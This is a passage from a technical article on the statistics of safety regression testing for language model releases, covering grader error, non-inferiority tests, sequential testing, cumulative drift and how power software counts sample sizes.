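where σ²_s is the variance of the systems' true scores. On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, this ceiling was 0.600, well below the conventional standard of 0.8. But the nine graders included a deliberately weak model, an outdated one and a duplicate that ran through a different provider. With only the six current models, the ceiling rose to 0.798, and it was between 0.829 and 0.929 on the other three sets of items. A reliability figure therefore means little unless the evaluator also reports which graders were eligible.

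The smallest detectable difference is more useful for a regression test. Using all nine graders to estimate the variance, Anand estimates that this difference is 0.40 to 1.09 points on a scale from 0 to 5 with one grader and unlimited items. Those figures are thresholds for significance, so for 80% power the difference must be roughly 0.57 to 1.56 points.

The ceiling rose to 0.986 (interval 0.934 to 1.000), and so nearly disappeared, when graders chose the better of two answers instead of scoring each separately, although this experiment had only 11 systems and four graders. However, in pairwise grading a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first, and one system won 25 points more often. To offset this bias, the evaluator should show every pair in both orders.

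Safety evaluations also need to let the grader declare a tie. In the running example, both versions answer safely on 96.2% of items. A grader forced to choose on those items would guess or judge by style. Even if it guessed at random on ties and chose correctly on every real flip, the test would need about 78,500 shared items instead of 2,041.

Anand studied general answer quality across quite different models, and σ²_sg may be much smaller for two versions of one model. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found that, in safety and ideology applications, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than ones that accounted for the choice of grader, its instructions and other settings, so the corrected standard errors were about two to three times as large.

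Differences between three graders accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score on 141 answers to prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. In a separate experiment on human preferences between chatbots, the usual 95% intervals contained the average over all graders and instructions only 78% of the time with 2,000 comparisons. This rate was lower than with 100 comparisons because the extra data narrowed the interval around one grader's biased answer.

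These figures overstate the problem for regression testing because they describe single scores. Much of the variance between graders comes from differences in general strictness, which cancel when one grader labels both versions. The interaction between grader and tested model doesn't cancel, and Messing lists it among the things the analysis doesn't capture. The 53% to 70% therefore applies to a claim such as "this model is unsafe 3% of the time", and shouldn't be used to widen the error bars on a difference.

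Averaging several graders reduces the variance only if they make different mistakes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that errors had correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 within panels of Qwen3 graders on one test, and 0.66 to 0.71 within panels of MiniMax graders. By the design effect formula, five graders with a correlation of 0.95 are equivalent to about 1.04 independent graders. Anand found that open-weight graders from different model families disagreed 2.17 times as much as graders from the same family, so a mixed panel is better.

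### Correcting the labels with human judgments

If an evaluator knows the grader's error rates, rearranging the first formula in this section gives the true violation rate:

p = (flagged rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction, with error rates estimated from human-labelled answers. The correction removes the bias from the estimate but doesn't restore the lost power. Dividing by 0.88 enlarges the difference and its standard error by the same factor, so the test statistic stays the same. Uncertainty about the error rates also adds noise.

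The correction can also make a comparison less accurate. Estimating one set of error rates and applying it to both models takes less work, but in the biology example it moved the two estimates of the gap from −12.7 and −11.5 points to −33.0 and −21.8 respectively, when the true gap was +4.8. Fiedler therefore advises measuring the error rates separately for each model. Even with separate rates, the correction gave intervals more than 90 points wide. Another method starts from the human labels for each model and uses the grader's labels to reduce noise. It got the direction right but overestimated the gap at 13 to 15 points.

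Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, build the uncertainty about error rates into the test's cutoff. Their test asks whether one model's violation rate is below a tolerance t. People label a small set containing m₁ unsafe and m₀ safe answers, which supplies estimates of TPR and FPR, and the grader labels a much larger set of n answers. A model exactly at the tolerance would have a flagged rate of a = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × t. The model passes at the 5% level if its flagged rate is below

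a − 1.645 × √( a(1 − a)/n + t² × TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁ + (1 − t)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀ )

The first term under the root is the noise in the grader's labels, and the other two come from estimating the error rates. Having fewer human labels lowers the cutoff, so the model has to do better to pass.

The alternative is to ignore the grader and test the human labels alone. For large samples, Feng and colleagues prove that using the grader gives more power only if

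(TPR − FPR)² > [ t² × TPR(1 − TPR)/p + (1 − t)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/(1 − p) ] / ( p(1 − p) )

This condition is harder to meet when the violation rate is low. For a model with a true rate of 2%, a tolerance of 3% and the grader from the running example, the left side is 0.77 and the right side is 1.17, so the grader doesn't help. With 1,000 human labels, a test that uses only those labels has about 60% power. Adding 20,000 grader labels and using the corrected cutoff gives about 55%, and unlimited grader labels would give only 58%. The grader's FPR would have to be below about 1.2% for it to be worth using.

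The method does better where failures are common. Feng and colleagues' main simulation uses a tolerance of 25%. For a model with a true failure rate of 15%, the right side is only 0.40, and the same grader passes easily. They also warn that their normal approximations may be inaccurate for rare failures or very small human-labelled sets. Their test compares one model with a fixed tolerance, so comparing two versions would require separate grader error rates for each version.

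When violations are rare, human reviewers are more useful checking the answers the grader flags than labeling randomly chosen ones. Measuring a half-point gap in the FPR from random answers would take about 14,000 human labels per version. Checking every flagged answer removes all the false positives, provided that the reviewers make no mistakes. The reviewers shouldn't know which version wrote each answer. In the running example, this would reduce the number of items needed per version from 8,157 to 4,262 and take about 360 human checks in total.

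The unsafe answers that the grader misses are much harder to find, since only about 1 in 480 of the old version's unflagged answers is unsafe. However, the TPR has to fall a lot to hide a regression. It would have to drop from 90% on the old version to 60% on the new one to completely hide the rise in unsafe answers from 2% to 3%.

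## Showing that a new version is no worse, and testing every release

In the tests so far, the evaluator assumes that nothing has changed unless the data strongly contradict this. That suits the investigation of a suspected fault, but as a release rule it rewards weak testing, because a real rise is less likely to be significant when the developer runs fewer items. With 200 items, the new version in the running example would show no significant rise about 86% of the time.

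Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, simulated a developer who releases every update in which tests detect no harm. The tests covered 32 categories with 512 examples each, and in one category the average score fell by slightly more than the developer's tolerance. The developer's rule released this update in 99.7% of trials, while a rule requiring positive evidence of safety released it in 2.6%. The first figure is so high partly because the harm exceeded the tolerance by less than a quarter of a standard error, which hardly any test could detect. The correction for multiple tests also contributed, by making harm harder to detect in each category. With a single category, the developer's rule released the update in 92.7% of trials.

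### Reversing the hypotheses

A non-inferiority test makes the opposite assumption. The evaluator sets a non-inferiority margin, M, which is the largest rise in the violation rate that counts as "no worse". The null hypothesis is that the true rise is at least M, and the new version passes only if the data contradict this. With paired items, the test statistic is

t = (M − d̄) / (s / √n)

where d̄ is the observed rise and s is the standard deviation of the paired differences. With many items, the new version passes a one-sided 5% test if t is above 1.645. Under the same assumptions as before, t follows a noncentral t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom and

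μ = (M − Δ)√n / σ

If the true rise is exactly M, μ is zero and the version has a 5% chance of passing, regardless of the number of items. A larger rise makes μ negative and the chance smaller still. For an 80% chance of passing, μ has to be 1.645 + 0.842, which gives

n = 6.18 × σ² / (M − Δ)²

Suppose the margin is one percentage point, the two versions are equally safe overall, and 2% of items flip. The test needs about 1,240 shared items for 80% power and about 2,160 for 95%. If the new version is half a point worse, it is only half as far from the margin, and 80% power takes about 4,940 items. If it is half a point better, 550 are enough.

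The next table compares this test with the rule of releasing any version that shows no significant rise. The worse version is the one from the running example, and the unchanged version has a flip rate of 2%. The figures use the normal approximation, which is rough for 200 items.

| Items | Worse version released: no significant rise | Worse version released: non-inferiority | Unchanged version released: no significant rise | Unchanged version released: non-inferiority |
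|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 86% | 5% | 97.5% | 26% |
| 1,240 | 41% | 5% | 97.5% | 80% |
| 2,160 | 18% | 5% | 97.5% | 95% |
| 4,940 | 1% | 5% | 97.5% | over 99.9% |

A non-inferiority test swaps the two kinds of error. In a test for a regression, the chance of releasing a worse version is one minus the power, so it depends on the number of items. In a non-inferiority test, that chance is at most α, which the evaluator chooses, and running too few items mostly delays harmless updates. Feng and colleagues assign the errors the same way when they certify one model against a fixed tolerance. A regulator like the one in Kaur's example, who considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as a needless delay, might lower α to 1%, which raises the number of items needed from 1,240 to about 2,010.

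An equivalence test requires evidence that the change is smaller than M in both directions, which takes about 1,710 items here. It is the wrong test for most releases because a much safer version would fail it.

Some developers will want a version to pass separately on each of ten kinds of harm. Unlike a search for regressions, this requires no correction for multiple tests. The standard argument, given by Zhang and colleagues, is that an unsafe version exceeds the margin in at least one category and has at most a 5% chance of passing there, so its chance of passing all ten is also at most 5%. However, requiring a pass in every category lowers power. If each category has 80% power and the results are independent, an unchanged version passes all ten only 11% of the time. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 2,680 items per category. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments on a public digit-recognition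 dataset, their procedure kept the old model in every run because the test lacked power, even when further training had improved average accuracy.

### When the versions rarely disagree

The formula can fail when few items flip. If none flip, s is zero, t is infinite, and the new version passes even a test of ten items. The rise can't exceed the flip rate, so it is safer to use the 95% upper bound on the flip rate. With no flips in 299 items, that bound is just under 1%.

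Balachandran (2026), in *Pay Only for Disagreement*, applies this idea to classifiers, where two models that give the same answer are either both right or both wrong. If the models disagree on few enough inputs, the evaluator can pass the update without labelling anything. In the study, 56% of the harmless updates passed this way. When the models disagree more often, people label only a sample of the disagreements.

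The saving doesn't apply to chat answers, which almost always differ in wording, and Balachandran excludes open-ended answers scored by a judge. The saving could apply to an agent that either authorizes or declines an action. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, suggests tracking the share of requests on which successive versions choose a different type of outcome, but warns that this share misses changes in the content of an answer. A small share therefore limits the rise in unsafe behaviour only if safety depends on the outcome type alone.

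### Who chooses the margin

Narrowing the margin from one point to half a point raises the requirement from 1,240 items to about 4,950, so a developer who pays for the test has a reason to prefer a wide margin. The EU's Code of Practice can add another reason. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, developers can avoid publishing summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports if a model qualifies as "similarly safe or safer".

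Drug regulators have long experience with this problem. *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation* (Gladstone and Vach, 2014) describes two principles in regulators' guidelines for setting the margin, which is the largest loss of benefit a trial allows. The new drug should keep a set share, typically at least half, of the established drug's benefit, and the loss should be no larger than doctors would accept. The trial should use the narrower of the two resulting margins.

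The first principle works badly for safety evaluations. If safety training had cut a model's violation rate from 40% to 2%, keeping half of that benefit would allow a rate of 21%. The margin has to come from the second principle, a judgment about harm. That judgment is easier when the margin is expressed as a number of unsafe answers. A margin of one percentage point allows up to 10,000 more per million requests like those in the test. The people exposed to those answers, or a regulator acting for them, have a better claim to decide whether that is acceptable than the team waiting to release the model. Whoever decides should set the margin before seeing the results.

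A new version can pass the test and still be worse than the old one. Gladstone and Vach collected 174 medical trials and estimated, for each, the probability that a treatment declared non-inferior was worse than the old one. The median was 56%. This depends on their assumption that 69% of the treatments entering such trials were worse. When they assumed 50%, the average probability was 36%. In trials that counted successes and failures, the median margin was ten percentage points, which would allow a violation rate to rise from 2% to 12%.

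### A test that could not have found a difference

A careless test tends to miss regressions, and in a non-inferiority test that failure can be mistaken for evidence of safety. *Through the looking glass*, a guide to non-inferiority trials in medicine, points out that these trials have no internal check on whether they could have detected a difference. European regulators suggest adding a placebo group where possible, but denying patients a proven treatment is often unethical. An evaluator can more easily include a deliberately weakened model, as Kaplan did by training one on harmful advice. If the evaluation can't distinguish that model from the old version, a pass is only weak evidence that the new version is no worse.

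Anything that makes the two groups look more alike also makes the test easier to pass. According to *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials*, if 10% of patients switch to the other treatment, the probability of wrongly declaring non-inferiority can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%. Grader errors have a similar effect. With the grader from the previous section, a one-point rise is measured as 0.88 points. With 3,560 shared items, a version exactly one point worse would then pass about 9% of the time instead of 5%. The evaluator can correct this by reducing the margin to 0.88 points, which raises the number of items needed for 80% power from about 3,560 to 4,590.

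The old version also has to be safe enough to serve as a baseline. *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions* argues that comparing two treatments adds little knowledge when neither has much evidence behind it. Likewise, a model that is no worse than an untested predecessor may still be unsafe.

### Reporting the largest change that remains possible

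For each comparison that found no drift, Kaplan reports the smallest range around zero that contains the 90% confidence interval. One-sided tests at the 5% level reject changes outside that range in either direction. On self-interest questions with reasoning on, the Qwen model trained on 75% harmful answers was within 3 points of the model trained only on correct answers, and within 4.3 points in a second training run. The bound was 2.5 points when the harmful examples were in the prompt instead of the training data. For Llama after training on correct advice, Kaplan couldn't rule out a drift of 5 points.

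For a safety regression, only the upper limit on the rise matters, which is the observed rise plus 1.645 standard errors. If 200 items produce two newly unsafe answers and two newly safe ones, the observed rise is zero, but the data are compatible with a true rise of up to about 1.6 points. With 1,240 items, the same rate of changed answers and again no observed rise, the limit is about 0.7 points.

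Readers who disagree about the margin can each compare the reported limit with their own margin. The 5% guarantee holds for any margin a reader fixes independently of the result, but fails if someone looks at the limit first and then calls a slightly larger number acceptable. Kaplan acknowledges that the 5-point reference in the study was a planning figure, not a bound fixed before the measurements. The limits also exclude variation between server sessions, and a narrow limit for Qwen with reasoning on doesn't apply with reasoning off.

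A release decision still needs a margin. Kaplan's method and a non-inferiority test use the same interval, so an evaluator can fix the margin in advance and publish the limit as well.

### False alarms and false passes over many releases

A developer who tests 20 unchanged versions at the 5% level, each on fresh items, has a 64% chance of at least one significant result. About half of these false positives would look like improvements, so the chance of at least one false regression alarm is 40%.

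A non-inferiority test can pass an unsafe version by chance, and this becomes more likely if the developer keeps adjusting a failed version and testing it again. Zhang and colleagues simulated a search through 100 harmful candidates using one set of test data. Without a correction, the search released a harmful candidate in 97.5% of trials. Dividing the 5% significance level among the candidates cut this to 3.0%. Under their procedure, the old model therefore stays in use after a failed test, and a repaired version needs new data unless the original plan allowed for further attempts.

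The developer can also limit the risk over a series of releases. Balachandran divides one error budget among them, giving the kth release a share proportional to 1/k². These shares have a finite sum, so the budget covers any number of releases. If the budget is 5%, the first release gets about 3% and the twentieth about 0.008%. For the one-point margin and 2% flip rate, the first would need about 1,480 items and the twentieth about 4,290. A developer who knew there would be exactly 20 releases could split the budget equally and use 2,660 items for each.

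A lifetime guarantee makes sense if a single unsafe release could be catastrophic. If the harm from a bad release is modest and easy to reverse, accepting a 5% risk with each release may be more sensible than running ever larger tests.

### Looking before the end

Evaluators often want to check results as they arrive. Testing halfway and again at the end, with a cutoff of 1.960 both times, raises the false alarm rate to 8.3%, and five evenly spaced tests raise it to 14%.

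Planned interim looks avoid this by using a stricter cutoff. With two looks, a cutoff of 2.178 at each keeps the overall false-alarm rate at 5%. In the running example, 80% power then takes up to 2,266 shared items instead of 2,041. But the test has a 46% chance of detecting the regression at 1,133 items, so it uses about 1,740 on average when the regression is real. If nothing has changed, it nearly always needs all 2,266. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) uses "alpha spending", in which the evaluator decides in advance how much of the significance level to use at each look.

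An anytime-valid test lets the evaluator check the results after every item and stop at any point. Kotawala's version treats the flips as coin tosses, as McNemar's test does. For each possible bias of the coin from 1% to 99%, it calculates how many times as probable the observed flips are with that bias as with a fair coin. The evaluator averages these ratios and reports a difference once the average reaches 20. If the coin is fair, the average behaves like the wealth of a gambler who starts with 1 and plays only fair games. Such a gambler has at most a one in 20 chance of ever reaching 20.

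Kotawala estimates that this freedom multiplies the number of items needed by 2.15 in a test of 12,032 questions. At that rate, the running example would need about 4,390 items. In simulations based on two pairs of models, a test with this freedom used on average 1.84 to 2.32 times as many items as a fixed test designed for the same difference. Such a test can still save items when the regression is much larger than expected, because the evaluator can stop as soon as the evidence is clear.

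For one of Kotawala's comparisons, a fixed test would need 5,787 questions to detect the gap with 80% power. The stricter anytime-valid test would need about 12,440, slightly more than the benchmark has. Kotawala also says the actual results don't reach the stricter test's threshold, but that seems to be a mistake, since 1,680 flips one way and 1,454 the other give an average ratio of about 80.

*An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) describes an anytime-valid test with a user-set tolerance, which keeps trivial changes from raising an alarm. The test still raises an alarm only when there is enough evidence of a change, so the absence of an alarm doesn't show that the new version is no worse. Balachandran's method can support either conclusion, that the new version is worse or that it is no worse. It maintains a confidence interval that stays valid however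 often the evaluator checks the results. It passes the update when the interval's upper limit falls below the margin and raises an alarm when the lower limit rises above zero.

### Drift that each test misses

Suppose five successive updates each raise the violation rate by 0.2 percentage points, with a flip rate of 2.6%. A test with 2,040 items detects each rise about 9% of the time. The chance that all five tests miss the rise is 63%, although the total rise is 1 percentage point, which the test was designed to detect.

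A non-inferiority test against the previous version doesn't stop small regressions from adding up. With a one-point margin, a 0.2-point rise in the failure rate is acceptable at every release. Medical researchers call the resulting decline "bio-creep".

Feng, Emerson and Simon simulated this for medical software that classifies patients, with a margin of five points. In one simulation, each proposed update worsened one of two accuracy measures by 2.5 points and improved the other by 1.25, with the two measures switching roles at each update. In another, the proposed updates improved for a while and then alternately declined and recovered. The table gives the share of true cases that the software in use at the end identified.

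| Each update compared with | Steady decline (first version: 78.8%) | Improvement, then ups and downs (first version: 69.7%) |
|---|---|---|
| Last approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| First version | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Every earlier approved version | 77.8% | 79.9% |

Comparing only with the last version allowed a loss of seven points in the first simulation. Comparing only with the first version worked there but failed in the second, because once the software had improved, an update could lose much of the gain and still match the original. Comparing with every earlier approved version did well in both simulations, but it was slower to accept good updates. When every proposed update was a large improvement, it averaged 75.3% over the whole run, against 77.1% for comparing only with the last version.

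A simpler remedy for a safety evaluation is to test each release against both its predecessor and a fixed older version. The margin against the fixed version then limits the total rise in the violation rate instead of the rise per release. *A victim of its own progress*, a paper on migraine drugs, similarly recommends basing margins partly on the original drug's trials against placebo. When a later version proves clearly safer than the fixed one, the developer should make it the new fixed version, so that later releases are held to the lower rate. The closer the total rise gets to the margin, the more items are needed to show that a release is within it. If the violation rate has already risen by 0.6 points and the margin is 1 point, 80% power takes about 7,700 items at a flip rate of 2%.

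The comparison with an old version also becomes noisier as the two models fail on fewer of the same items. If the failures of the fifth update were unrelated to those of the original, the flip rate would be 4.88%, and a test with 2,040 items would detect the one-point rise only 53% of the time instead of 80%.

Comparing a new version with all approved versions can work badly when outside conditions change. In a simulation where the better of two versions kept changing, Feng, Emerson and Simon's policy of doing this did worse on average than never updating, 68.7% against 71.2%. Attack methods against language models change too, so an old version's advantage on last year's jailbreaks may not hold for this year's.

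Another way to prevent decline is to accept only changes that show an improvement. *TAME* (2026) tested this on systems that repeatedly edit their own prompts. When any apparent gain was enough to accept an edit, 7 of 10 runs at some point deployed a prompt more than 0.02 worse than an earlier one. Requiring a gain of at least one standard error prevented this in all 10 runs and achieved about the same final improvement with a third of the edits. Requiring two standard errors left the final score 0.02 lower. This approach suits changes meant to improve the measured score, but a developer releasing a faster or more capable model can't expect a measurable safety gain every time.

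Repeated use also makes the items less useful for measuring safety. If developers adjust each version after seeing its failures on a fixed set, later versions will improve on those prompts without necessarily becoming safer elsewhere. *RADE* recommends testing every update on both a persistent set and a fresh one. The old version has to answer the fresh items too, so the developer can't rely on its stored scores and needs to keep it available to run.

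## Working out the number of items before the test

An evaluator has to combine all these considerations into one number of items before seeing how the new version performs. A workable order is:

1. State the smallest rise that matters.
2. Run a pilot to estimate the flip rate, the intraclass correlation and the grader's error rates.
3. Calculate a first number of items from the flip rate.
4. Adjust it for related items, grader errors and the choice of test.
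5. Simulate the whole test and change the number until the power is high enough.

The smallest rise that matters shouldn't be based on the pilot's results, because differences in small samples often disappear. Asjad (2026), in *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code*, tested which parts of decompiled code (source code reconstructed from a compiled program) help a language model recover good variable names. With 12 textbook functions, type labels seemed to add 0.054 to the naming score, with a p-value of 0.021. With all 25 functions, the estimate was −0.005. Anyone who had sized a follow-up study to detect a gain of 0.054 would have planned for an effect that probably didn't exist.

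### A first number

The flip rate depends on the two violation rates and on the share of the old version's failures that persist in the new one. In the running example, 2% of items are unsafe in the old version and 1.2% are unsafe in both, so 60% of the old failures persist. The table shows the results of McNemar's formula for other cases, with the flip rate in brackets.

| Old rate → new rate | 90% of old failures persist | 60% persist | Failures unrelated |
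|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% → 0.2% | 9,420 (0.12%) | 14,130 (0.18%) | 23,520 (0.30%) |
| 0.5% → 1% | 1,880 (0.6%) | 2,830 (0.9%) | 4,680 (1.5%) |
| 1% → 2% | 940 (1.2%) | 1,410 (1.8%) | 2,320 (3.0%) |
| 2% → 2.5% | 2,830 (0.9%) | 6,590 (2.1%) | 13,810 (4.4%) |
| 2% → 3% | 1,100 (1.4%) | 2,040 (2.6%) | 3,830 (4.9%) |
| 2% → 4% | 470 (2.4%) | 710 (3.6%) | 1,150 (5.8%) |
| 5% → 6% | 1,570 (2.0%) | 3,920 (5.0%) | 8,160 (10.4%) |
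| 10% → 12% | 780 (4.0%) | 1,960 (10.0%) | 3,850 (19.6%) |
| 20% → 25% | 280 (9.0%) | 660 (21.0%) | 1,100 (35.0%) |

Each entry is the number of shared items needed for 80% power, assuming unrelated items and perfect labels. The last column is also very close to the number each version needs if the versions answer separate sets. Some entries in the 90% column imply only 11 to 15 flips, so the evaluator should check them with the exact calculation. In the other two columns, an exact test needs up to about 2/Δ more items, which is 200 for a rise of one percentage point and 2,000 for a rise of a tenth of a point.

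### Why the adjustments don't multiply

Suppose the evaluator writes ten variants of each request, with an intraclass correlation of 0.1, and uses the grader that catches 90% of unsafe answers and flags 2% of safe ones. Clustering alone multiplies the 2,041 items by 1.9. Grader errors alone raise the number to about 6,370, a factor of 3.1. With both, the test needs about 8,200 items, fewer than the 12,100 or so that multiplying by both factors would give.

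In the simulation, each request has ten variants, and when an update makes a request riskier, several of its variants become newly unsafe together. The simulated grader also flags some safe answers as unsafe at random, as often for harmless requests as for risky ones. These false flags add variance without making variants of the same request more alike, so they lower the intraclass correlation of the recorded differences.

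The grader multiplies every true difference by 0.88 on average, so the covariance between two variants is multiplied by 0.88² and falls from 0.0026 to 0.0020. The recorded flip rate rises from 2.6% to 6.3%. The intraclass correlation of the recorded results is therefore 0.0020/0.063, or about 0.032, and the earlier formulas give a design effect of 1.29 instead of 1.9.

It is easier to add the costs. The squared difference that the test has to detect also shrinks by 0.88², which cancels the shrinkage in the covariance. Clustering therefore adds the same number of items however many random errors the grader makes:

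| Labels | Items if all were unrelated | Added by clustering | Total items | Requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 2,041 | 1,837 | 3,878 | 388 |
| Grader alone | 6,371 | 1,837 | 8,208 | 821 |
| Grader, with people checking every flag | 2,477 | 1,837 | 4,314 | 432 |

The last row assumes that the reviewers make no mistakes. Checking about 360 flagged answers would save writing nearly 400 requests. Once checking has removed the false flags, clustering accounts for over 40% of the items, so it is then worthwhile to write fewer variants of more requests. Writing five variants of each of 659 requests reduces the total to about 3,290 items.

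The addition depends on the grader's errors being independent from one variant to the next. A grader that misreads one answer about medication doses may misread all ten. If its errors were identical across all variants of a request, the test would need about 47,000 items, so the 12,100 from multiplying isn't a safe upper limit.

The evaluator can calculate the flip rate and the intraclass correlation from the pilot's graded results rather than guess them. Those figures already include the grader's noise, so the only remaining correction is to reduce Δ from 1 point to 0.88. Applying a separate factor for grader noise would count it twice.

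### Simulating the test

A simulation for the running example has these steps:

1. Create 821 requests and decide how the regression is spread among them. One spread that fits an intraclass correlation of 0.1 makes 3.7% of requests 27 points riskier, with flips in the two directions balancing everywhere else.
2. For each of a request's ten variants, draw whether each version's answer is truly safe or unsafe.
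3. Turn the true labels into recorded ones, using the grader's error rates.
4. Run the planned analysis, here a t test on the 821 request averages.
5. Repeat many times and count how often the test reports a rise, then do the same with no average rise to check the false alarm rate.

The estimate of power is accurate to about 2.5 percentage points with 1,000 repetitions and about 0.8 with 10,000. If the pilot is large enough, an evaluator can draw whole requests from it at random instead of inventing them. Doing so also reproduces any errors that the grader repeats across variants.

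Step 4 has to use the same test that the evaluator will run. Asjad's registered plan required a p-value below 0.05 from a signed-rank test on five pairs, but the smallest p-value that test can give with five pairs is 0.0625, so no effect of any size could have met the criterion. Asjad reported this as a defect in the plan and extended the study to more functions. A simulation would have revealed the defect within seconds by returning a power of zero.

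Simulated power can also fall slightly when the evaluator adds items. The *G\*Power 3.1 manual* (2017), the guide to a free program for power analysis, plots this zigzag for the exact test of a single proportion. It happens because an exact test's actual false-positive rate can be below the 5% limit, and the gap changes with each added observation. The exact test on flips behaves the same way, so in the running example ten flips are less likely than nine to give a significant result. Before settling on a number of items, the evaluator should check that somewhat larger numbers also reach the target power.

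When the number of items is fixed and the simulation shows too little power, an evaluator can use G\*Power's "compromise" analysis, which calculates both error rates from a chosen ratio between them. With 1,000 shared items, a one-sided test of the running example has a 5% false alarm rate and misses the regression 38% of the time. Setting the two rates equal makes each about 16%. An evaluator more worried about misses could accept more false alarms to reduce them further, as long as they choose the ratio before the test.

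### How far to trust a pilot

The calculated number of items is only as accurate as the pilot's estimates. In the running example, a pilot of 500 items yields about 13 flips. Even with perfect labels and unrelated items, the 95% interval for the flip rate then runs from about 1.4% to 4.4%, so the required number of items ranges from about 1,100 to 3,500. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of the flip rate takes about 100 flips, or 3,850 items, nearly twice as many as the test itself needs.

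The intraclass correlation is even harder to estimate. If the pilot's 500 items were 50 requests with ten variants each, the estimate of 0.032 would have a standard error of about 0.027. The pilot could not rule out a correlation of zero, for which the test would need about 6,400 items, or one of 0.085, for which it would need about 11,200.

Asjad underestimated how many functions the study needed. Asjad measured a standard deviation of 0.080 for the paired differences on five textbook functions, and projected from this that 12 functions could detect a difference of 0.065. The minimum detectable difference was actually 0.133 with 12 functions and 0.071 with all 25. Given the variability of the full set, detecting a difference of 0.065 would take about 30 functions.

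The variance estimated from a random sample is correct on average, so Asjad is only partly right to call projections from a small pilot optimistic by construction. But with five normally distributed differences, the estimate is too low 59% of the time. The 95% interval for the true standard deviation runs from 0.048 to 0.23, so the full set's value of about 0.127 was not unusual. The number of items needed depends on the square of the standard deviation, so the true requirement could have been eight times the estimate.

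Repeating an experiment can also change the estimate of how many items are needed. When Asjad repeated the measurement on 12 newly written functions with identical inputs, the minimum detectable difference rose by 44%, from 0.039 to 0.056. Detecting a difference of 0.039 at the new noise level would take about twice as many functions.

The easiest remedy is to use records from earlier releases, which may contain hundreds of flips. Without them, the evaluator can plan for a flip rate near the top of the plausible range. For example, 13 flips in 500 items give a one-sided 80% upper confidence limit of 3.4%, which raises the plan from 2,041 items to about 2,670. The evaluator can also count flips midway through the test, as Stark and colleagues suggest, and correct the plan.

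### Power calculated after the test

Recalculating the test's power from the results, with the observed difference in place of Δ, adds no information beyond the p-value. For a test statistic z, this "observed power" is almost exactly Φ(|z| − 1.960), so each p-value corresponds to one observed power. A p-value of 0.05 always gives 50%, and one of 0.50 always gives about 10%.

Suppose two evaluators each use 1,000 items in the running example. One finds 14 newly unsafe items and 11 newly safe, so z is 0.6 and the observed power is 9%. The other finds 23 and 6, so z is 3.16 and the observed power is 88%. Both ran the same test against the same regression, so its actual power was 50% each time. Every non-significant result has an observed power below 50%, so an evaluator who gets one can always attribute it to too little power, as the first evaluator might.

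Kotawala cites Hoenig and Heisey's 2001 criticism of this practice and acknowledges that, for any single comparison, the ratio of actual to required questions also adds no information to the p-value when it is calculated at the observed gap. Kotawala defends the ratio as easier to interpret and to combine with corrections for clustering and multiple tests. That is reasonable as long as readers don't take the ratio as separate evidence.

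The flip rate measures how noisy the comparison was but doesn't show which version did better. The first evaluator found 25 flips in 1,000 items, so the minimum detectable difference was 2.80 × √(0.025/1,000), or about 1.4 percentage points. This minimum is worth reporting next to the confidence interval.

### What the software counts

Power calculators differ in what their "sample size" refers to, and misreading it can double or halve the test. Many use Cohen's h, the difference between two rates after an arcsine transformation:

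h = 2 arcsin √p_new − 2 arcsin √p_old

The transformation gives rates near 0% and rates near 50% about the same variance. If each version is tested on a separate set of items, each set then needs 2 × 7.85/h² items. For a rise from 2% to 3%, h is 0.0644 and the formula gives 3,789 items per version, close to the 3,827 from Pearson's test.

Kotawala says that G\*Power and the R package pwr return half of this, 7.85/h². For rates of 65% and 60%, that would be 736 items per group instead of 1,471. If that were true, many users would be running tests with about 50% power.

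Kotawala's formula, 7.85/h², appears to be wrong for comparing two groups. R Documentation's *Power calculation for two proportions (same sample sizes)* defines the package's n as the number of observations per sample. The pwr package's *pwr vignette* compares 55% with 50%, where h is 0.1002, and the function returns 1,564.5 per group. That is 2 × 7.85/h², whereas Kotawala's formula gives 782. The smaller formula applies when one sample is compared with a fixed rate. In the vignette's example, which tests a coin that lands heads 65% of the time against a fair one, a different function returns 84.5 flips, which is 7.85/h². Kotawala may have confused the two functions.

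UCLA's *two independent proportions power analysis* uses G\*Power to compare rates of 30% and 15% and gets 121 people per group. The h formula gives 119, and half of that would be 59. UCLA used version 3.0.10 and Kotawala names version 3.1, so the example isn't conclusive, but users would surely have noticed an update that halved their sample sizes.

Multiplying the output of pwr by 1 − ρ therefore works well, although Kotawala says it gives half the right number. In the running example, it gives about 1,980 shared items, within 3% of the 2,041 from McNemar's formula.

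The table shows what several functions count and roughly what each should return for the running example.

| Function | What the sample size counts | Running example |
|---|---|---|
| pwr, two proportions | Items for each version | 3,789 |
| G\*Power, two independent proportions | Items for each version | 3,830 |
| Stata, two proportions | Items for both versions together | 7,650 |
| G\*Power, exact McNemar test | Items that both versions answer | 2,200 |

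Stata's *power twoproportions* has separate settings for the total sample size and the size of each group, so a user who mistakes the total for the group size would run twice as many items as necessary. In G\*Power, the "total sample size" for McNemar's test is the number of pairs, and each pair requires two graded answers.

It is also easy to enter the wrong odds ratio in G\*Power's McNemar function. The function takes the share of pairs that flip and an "odds ratio", which the manual defines as the ratio of flips in one direction to flips in the other. In the running example, this is 1.8/0.8, or 2.25. The usual odds ratio, which compares the two versions' odds of failure, is 1.52. Entering 1.52 by mistake would raise the required number of items to about 7,200.

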